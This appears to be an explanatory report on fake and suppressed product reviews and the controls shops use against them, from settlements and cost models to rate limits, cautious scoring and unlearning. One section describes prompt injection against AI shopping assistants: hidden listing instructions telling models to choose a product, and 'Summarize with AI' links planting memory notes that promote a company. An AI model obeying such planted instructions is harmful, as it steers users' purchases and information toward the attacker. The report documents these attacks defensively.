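In the largest of these cases, the clothing retailer Shein agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million over several complaints, including late deliveries and suppressed reviews. The FTC alleges that Shein automatically approved four- and five-star reviews with words such as "comfy", but put reviews of one to three stars with similar wording through extra screening that could delay or block them. It also allegedly suppressed reviews of returned items, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle claims it deceived U.S. shoppers* (2026). Shein didn't admit liability. The agreement, which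 would forbid it to suppress reviews for being negative, still needed a judge's approval, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Shein agrees to $100 million settlement over shipping and product reviews*.

Withholding honest reviews can inflate a product's rating as effectively as adding false ones. If 60 customers give a dress five stars and 40 give it two, its average is 3.8. If the shop withholds half of the two-star reviews, the average rises to 4.25. Every published review is honest, so a search for fake accounts would find nothing.

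In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority obtained commitments from Google in January 2025 and Amazon in June 2025 to act against fake reviews and the businesses that benefit from them. Both cases began under older consumer law, which, unlike the 2024 act, didn't let the authority fine companies directly. In the EU, the European Commission and national authorities asked Shein in May 2025 how it kept its ratings and reviews from misleading shoppers, as part of a wider investigation. China's revised law explicitly bans businesses from using fake purchases, false reviews or malicious returns to harm a rival on the same platform.

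### When an assistant reads the ratings

More than one in three American consumers had used AI tools for online shopping by September 2025, according to an Adobe survey cited by Fortune (2025). Unlike machine-written reviews used as training data, a false rating can influence these tools without retraining. It can take effect as soon as a tool reads the page, and deleting it removes the effect just as quickly.

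In November 2026, Search Engine Journal published an experiment on how easily assistants fall for a false listing. Nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made a total of 6,156 shopping trips to buy six kinds of Christmas present. On each trip the model could search the listings, ask the shopper a question and buy. In 3,240 of the trips, one of the ten listings was an obvious fake, rated 5.0 across tens of thousands of reviews and priced at no more than a quarter of the others. For example, the fake scented candle was $6, while the real ones were $24 to $40.

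| Model | Bought the fake |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% |
| Claude Haiku | 60% |
| All nine | 37% |

Each company's most capable model did better than its cheaper ones. The models wrote 315 times that a deal looked suspicious, but bought the fake in 137 of those cases. They never asked the shopper about the deal. Models bought the fake 65% of the time when it was listed first and 34% of the time otherwise.

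These results don't show how much the false rating contributed, because the fake was also extremely cheap. The models bought it on 19% of trips when the shopper had no preference, 40% when the shopper asked for the very best product and 53% when the shopper asked for the best value. The fake was the same each time, so both its rating and its price probably played a part.

A second set of trips comes closer to isolating the rating's effect. With the fake removed, the remaining listings for each present were nearly identical, and most had a single advantage, such as a better rating, a lower price or a full refund. The models chose the listing with 4.9 stars in 78% of 2,915 purchases and the cheaper one in 16%. The rating therefore strongly influenced the choice when little else differed. A larger discount might have changed more of the choices, so the result doesn't show that ratings generally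 influence models more than prices do. Measuring the effect of a false rating would require testing the same listing with different ratings at a fixed price.

If assistants do choose mainly by rating, small changes in rating could become more valuable to sellers. Suppose the kettle has 45 reviews averaging 4.4, and its highest-rated competitor averages 4.45. Ten bought five-star reviews, which cost about $200 in the earlier example, would raise the kettle's average to 4.51. People might hardly notice the difference, but an assistant that always picked the highest rating would switch to the kettle for every shopper. Each purchase would then enter the shop's log as evidence that customers prefer the kettle. If the kettle had started with 450 reviews, ten more would have raised its average only to 4.41.

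A dishonest shop that sells through its own website may not need to buy reviews. The experiment used the format Shopify uses to send product information to AI shopping agents, and the models accepted the numbers in it. If nobody checks those numbers, the shop can claim 39,000 reviews that don't exist. A marketplace such as Amazon calculates ratings itself, so a seller there still has to get reviews past its checks.

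The experiment tested the models directly, and finished shopping services may add their own protections. The listings were also invented and had no reviews, so the experiment did not test whether an assistant would detect that a product's reviews all sound alike.

### Notes planted in an assistant's memory

One listing in every trip also contained a hidden instruction telling AI models to choose it. This worked in only 14 of 6,156 trips, all with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Models can evidently learn to ignore instructions from a seller, but it's harder for them to ignore one that seems to come from the user.

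In February 2026 Microsoft described companies trying to exploit this through assistants' memories. Many assistants save facts about a user, such as a preference for short answers, and use them in later conversations. The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

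Microsoft's researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. There were probably others elsewhere. All 31 companies were real businesses, and some seem to have used free software marketed as a way to get into assistants' memories. The researchers counted attempts and didn't measure how often the prompts changed a recommendation. The effect varied between assistants, and some methods that had once worked on Microsoft's Copilot no longer did.

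A planted note is made to look like the user's own wish and influences only that user, whereas a fake review is made to look like another customer's experience and can influence everyone who sees the product. In this respect, the note resembles the 2013 attack that added false views to one person's YouTube history.

Honest customers can't offset the note either, because the assistant doesn't average a saved preference with anyone else's. A single note can also affect the answers to many later questions, because most of the prompts promoted a company as a source of information rather than a particular product. The shop can't find the note by looking for accounts with reviewers in common, since it never appears in the shop's data. The user can usually find and delete it in the assistant's settings, but first has to suspect that it's there.

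Someone can plant a note without posting a review, so the rules on fake reviews probably don't cover planted notes, though general laws against misleading consumers might.

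## Controls on a feedback pipeline, from collection to release

Fines deter only the sellers a regulator can catch, so a shop also has to make fake feedback a bad investment. Hurley, O'Mahony and Silvestre (2007), in *Attacking Recommender Systems*, weighed what attackers gain against what they spend, and found that they could profit even after paying for the ratings they inserted. In its simplest form, an attack pays when

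extra profit per day × days undetected > number of accounts × cost per account

Suppose 50 fake five-star ratings bring the kettle seller two extra sales a day, at a profit of $13 each. If the shop takes 60 days to find and remove the ratings, the seller earns $26 × 60 = $1,560. The table uses invented numbers to show how different controls change this amount.

| Controls | Extra profit per day | Days undetected | Accounts needed | Cost per account | Seller's net result |
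|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $26 | 60 | 50 | $1 | +$1,510 |
| Faster removal | $26 | 30 | 50 | $1 | +$730 |
| Proof of purchase | $26 | 60 | 50 | $20 | +$560 |
| Proof of purchase and faster removal | $26 | 30 | 50 | $20 | −$220 |
| Proof of purchase and half weight for linked accounts | $26 | 60 | 100 | $20 | −$440 |
| Proof of purchase and less exposure for products with few ratings | $13 | 60 | 50 | $20 | −$220 |

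When accounts cost a dollar, the attack pays for itself within two days, so faster removal alone is unlikely to deter the seller. The seller needs 39 days to break even if each rating requires a purchase, and loses money if one more control is added.

The formula probably understates the seller's gain, because the effect can outlast the fake ratings, as it did for the Amazon products that He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio studied.

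To see where each control acts, suppose someone opens an account on Monday and gives the kettle five stars on Tuesday.

### When the rating arrives

Many platforms send a code to a phone number before they open an account. Suppliers with banks of SIM cards sell these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) tracks their prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the study's averages for the year to July 2025. A code for Amazon cost $0.12, so fifty would cost $6. The average code cost $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, a difference the researchers attribute to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. When they tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

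ID rules can make fake accounts much more expensive, but they also make honest people easier to trace, so someone with an embarrassing illness may decide not to review a treatment for it.

A seller pays for a phone verification code once and can then use the account to rate many products, whereas requiring proof of purchase adds a cost to every rating. Paid reviewers can still buy the product and get a refund, but each of their reviews then costs about $20 in the example.

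Shopify, which provides software for online shops, has a similar rule in its store for add-on apps. A developer replying to Shopify's *Strengthening trust in App Store reviews* recalled that anyone could once review apps by opening a shop on a free trial. Shopify later limited reviews to shops on full paid plans. Such rules also exclude some people with real experience, such as a person who received the kettle as a gift or a shopkeeper who used an app during a free trial.

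Limiting the number of ratings per hour stops sudden bursts. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) describes a broader response. When Google Maps detects a spike in spam reviews, it removes the fakes, pauses new reviews, alerts the owner and shows visitors a banner explaining the pause. Yelp also sometimes pauses posting about a business that has suddenly attracted public attention. In 2025 it placed more than 1,450 alerts about such surges on American business pages and removed more than 80,000 reviews. A pause also blocks genuine customers, so a competitor might trigger one deliberately to keep a new business from collecting reviews. These controls would miss a seller who adds 50 ratings over two months, because that wouldn't cause a spike.

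Other checks look for automation and coordination. Amazon says it uses links between accounts, sign-in activity and review history. According to the company, its software screens each review before publication and posts the vast majority immediately. Amazon says it blocks reviews it is confident are fake, and its investigators look into the doubtful ones.

Yelp warns readers when many suspicious positive reviews come from one internet address, or when the reviewers may belong to a group that trades reviews. It placed 363 of these warnings in 2025. A shared address is weak evidence by itself, since guests who review a hotel over its Wi-Fi also share one.

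### What the shop keeps

If the shop stores Tuesday's rating only as "kettle, five stars", it can't remove the rating after learning that a fake account gave it. The shop also needs to record the account, the time, the purchase and any links to other accounts, such as a shared payment card.

The log should also record which recommendation led to each click. If fake ratings put the kettle near the top of a list, real customers will have clicked on it there, and the shop could give those clicks less weight. Deleting the clicks would discard some honest preferences, because a few of those customers may have liked the kettle.

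Old records can help detect an attack long after it happened. Amazon says its review checks use data going back to 1995. But the same records could also be used to identify people who wrote honest criticism. Law enforcement, government agencies and private parties regularly send Yelp legal demands for reviewers' personal information. Yelp says that in 2025 it avoided handing over information about 99% of the American accounts involved. A shop could reduce this risk by deleting identifying details after a year, but older fakes would then be harder to trace.

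A similar record would help with notes planted in an AI assistant's memory. Microsoft provides queries that companies can use to search their email and Teams messages for links containing a prefilled prompt with words such as "remember" or "trusted source". These searches identify people who may have clicked such a link, but not what their assistants saved. If an assistant recorded the source of each saved preference, its user could delete all the preferences from a particular website.

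### How much the rating counts

The shop has to decide how much influence Tuesday's rating should have. Capping each account's influence is most useful for clicks and votes, which one account can repeat hundreds of times. It does little against 50 accounts that each rate the kettle once, so the shop also needs a cap for each group of linked accounts.

In the one-number recommender described earlier, five fake ratings raised the kettle's score from 1.82 to 2.81. If the five accounts share a payment card and the shop counts them as one, the score rises only to 2.08. A family that shares a card would also count as one customer. This control fails if the shop can't link the accounts, which is likely when a seller recruits strangers who pay with their own cards.

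The shop can also wait before counting ratings from new accounts. Shopify doesn't publish app reviews that fall short of its trust standards, but may publish them automatically if they later meet those standards. If the shop in the example ignored ratings from new accounts for 30 days and still found the fakes after 60 days, the seller would have only 30 days to profit. A seller could open the accounts a month early, so the delay works better if it starts with the account's first purchase.

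Products with few ratings, usually the easiest to promote, need extra caution. A common method is to average a product's ratings with some imaginary ones:

score = (k × m + sum of the ratings) / (k + number of ratings)

Here m is the average rating of all kettles, and k is the number of imaginary ratings. The table uses m = 3.5 and k = 20.

| Product | Plain average | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|
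| Mediocre kettle, ten ratings of 2 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| The same kettle with five fake ratings of 5 | 3.00 | 3.29 |
| Excellent new kettle, ten ratings of 5 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Established kettle, 200 ratings averaging 4.5 | 4.50 | 4.41 |

The fake ratings now add 0.29 stars instead of a full star. But the excellent new kettle stays below the established one until it has 31 ratings, all five stars, which could take months if few people see it. The method also scores a bad product too highly until it has enough honest ratings.

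The shop could help new sellers by giving every new product a few randomly chosen places on recommendation lists, which fake ratings couldn't influence. But a seller could relist a bad kettle under another name to get more of these places.

There are also ranking methods designed for this problem. Golrezaei, Manshadi and Schneider (2020), in *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users*, studied a platform that can't tell real users from fake ones. They showed that the best learning algorithms for honest users can settle on very poor rankings when some users are fake. They designed algorithms that still find a good ranking efficiently, even if the platform doesn't know how many users are fake. The guarantees are theoretical and concern a ranking's overall quality, so a seller might still gain a few places.

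### Comparing models before release

On Sunday the shop retrains its recommender. Before releasing the new model, it can train comparison models on less data and check how often each model recommends each product. In the invented example below, one comparison model is trained without the past week's feedback and another without any feedback from new accounts. The table gives the share of shoppers who would see each product in their top ten.

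| Product | Without the past week | All feedback | Without new accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Umbrella, in a wet week | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Toaster | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

The kettle and the umbrella both rose sharply during the week. Only the kettle's rise depends on new accounts, so the shop should investigate it before release. An honest product that attracts many first-time customers would look equally suspicious, so the comparison can't prove fraud. It would also miss a slow attack that used older accounts. Each comparison takes another training run, which is expensive for a large shop.

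Average accuracy is a poor substitute for this check, as Lam and Riedl found with their fake MovieLens users. Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation*, found much the same with a newer kind of recommender, which generates a short code for the next product instead of scoring every product. To Amazon data on beauty products, they added 1% as many fake users as there were real ones. The share of test cases with the promoted product in the top ten changed by about 0.9 percentage points on average, from 0.07% in a model trained without the fakes. Accuracy was about 5% lower, but it also varied by about 3 points between runs, so an operator could easily have overlooked the drop.

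The automatic alarms described in engineering papers often monitor the whole system. For example, *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) describes a method for gradually removing inputs from models already in use. The method monitors prediction error and business results, and can pause or reverse a change if they cross a threshold. This should catch a general failure, but extra exposure for one product would hardly affect either measure.

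Alarms for individual products create more work. If a shop has a million products and 0.1% of the alarms go off by chance, its staff have 1,000 false alarms to investigate after every training run. They could start with products whose exposure depends heavily on new or suspect accounts.

Someone also has to be responsible for responding to alarms. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) describes a departure-airport recommender that started suggesting the most popular airport when one of its data sources failed. Three teams shared responsibility for the system, and a later review found gaps in ownership and monitoring. Nobody had attacked the system, but an alarm on each airport's share of recommendations would probably have revealed the problem.

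### Staged release and rollback

A staged release gives the new model to a small share of users first. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) simulates a system in which every retrained model has to pass two such trials. If the results of the first trial don't arrive within a time limit, the system goes back to the old model and alerts the operator instead of releasing an unverified model.

Testing the manipulated list on 1% of shoppers would limit how many people saw it. But the shop can measure the kettle's exposure without showing the list to anyone, so a trial mainly adds information about how shoppers respond. Fake accounts in the trial group could distort that information by clicking on the kettle.

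If the shop discovers the attack after release, it can restore last week's model within minutes. That model may depend on older versions of other parts of the system, such as the table of product similarities. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) therefore recommends recording all the parts a released model depends on and restoring them together. Rolling back also discards what the recommender learned from honest customers in the past week. If the fake ratings stay in the log, their effect will return the next time the shop trains a model.

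### Removing a rating from a trained model

Deleting the fake account doesn't remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it. For *ERASE*, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) interviewed senior team leaders at European companies whose recommenders serve millions of users. These companies' models reflected data deletions only after the next weekly or monthly retraining, and the retraining itself could take up to a day. In the kettle example, the seller would earn up to $780 more if retraining were another 30 days away.

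Machine unlearning methods are a faster alternative that adjusts the trained model instead of retraining it. *ERASE* tested seven of them on nine datasets and found that most were too slow or too unreliable for practical use. On one set of shopping sessions, a method designed for recommenders matched the quality of full retraining after removing spam, while a general-purpose method eliminated almost all of the model's accuracy.

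A newer method by Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues took 3.7 seconds in a test that removed interactions with unwanted products, compared with 4.8 hours for retraining. In tests on fake users, it brought the promoted product's exposure close to the level in a retrained model. Training for longer on the remaining data didn't work reliably, and on a dataset of toys it left the product's exposure further from the correct level than doing nothing.

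Unlearning can also harm honest sellers of similar products, because these recommenders give similar products codes that begin the same way. When the researchers completely removed a promoted beauty product's extra exposure, one version of their method kept accuracy at 97% of a retrained model's overall, but only 73% for products whose codes began like the promoted one's. Adding a term that protects those products largely solved the problem. A shop that removes fake ratings for a bad kettle should therefore check whether this has also made the recommender worse at suggesting good kettles.

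### What platforms disclose about their mistakes

Every control described here sometimes affects honest people, but platforms publish little data on how often this happens. Trustpilot, a review site, removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, 90% of them automatically, according to TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI*. The table compares this with figures from other platforms.

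| Platform | Period | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 2025 | About 22 million reviews submitted: 70% recommended, 17% not recommended, 11% removed by Yelp, 2% removed by their authors |
| Google Maps | 2025 | More than 1 billion reviews published, more than 292 million blocked or removed |
| Amazon | 2022 | More than 200 million suspected fake reviews blocked |
| Amazon | 2024 | More than 275 million blocked |
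| Amazon | 2025 | "Hundreds of millions" blocked |
| Trustpilot | 2024 | 4.5 million removed |

Yelp's figures are the most informative because they show what happened to all the reviews it received. But its software also takes a review's quality into account, so the 17% it didn't recommend (about 3.7 million reviews) must include many from honest customers who wrote too little. Amazon's rising numbers could mean that people posted more fakes, that Amazon detected them better, or that it wrongly blocked more honest reviews.

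Yelp, Google and Amazon don't say in these announcements how many honest reviews they removed or how many fakes they missed. If 1% of the reviews that Google blocked or removed were honest, it wrongly rejected about 2.9 million, and if 10% were, about 29 million. The companies also don't say how long fakes stayed visible or how much those fakes changed what shoppers saw, so outsiders can't put real numbers into the break-even formula. A platform could let independent auditors check a random sample of its decisions and publish the results without revealing how its filters work.

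### Wrongful removal and appeals

Authenticity checks can also hurt honest sellers. In July 2026, Shopify applied new checks to both old and new reviews in its app store. It warned that honest apps might lose reviews, because untrusted reviewers often rate many other apps to look legitimate.

Eleven days later, the developer of an event ticketing app posted *Destroying trust in App Store reviews* on Shopify's forum. The developer had rebuilt a list of the app's reviews from old notification emails and found that about eight of the 42 were missing. One missing five-star review came from a shop that had used the app for six years and brought in more than $36,000. None of the critical reviews had disappeared. A Shopify employee replied that the company had made a mistake in that day's rollout and was correcting it.

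Shopify restored most of this developer's missing reviews, but others in the discussion were still waiting. In *Real customer reviews removed in error (AI Speed & Auction+)*, another developer reported that an app had gone from 37 reviews to 17, and that Shopify hadn't said which ones it had removed or why. These accounts show that the appeal process was hard to use, because Shopify asked developers to list the reviews they wanted back without telling them which ones were missing. Developers with complaints are more likely to post, so we can't tell from these accounts how often Shopify was wrong.

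A better process would tell the reviewer and the seller which review the platform removed and give a general reason, such as "suspected payment". It could leave out the exact signal, since naming it would help sellers of fake reviews avoid it. The platform could also check its own billing records before asking anyone for evidence, since Shopify already knew whether a shop was a paying customer.

Honest developers also complained that the penalties were too light. If an app gains customers for a year through bought reviews and then loses only the reviews, its developer keeps the money those customers spent. Suspending the app would also cost the developer future sales, but a wrongful suspension does far more harm than the wrongful removal of one review, so suspension needs stronger evidence and a faster appeal.
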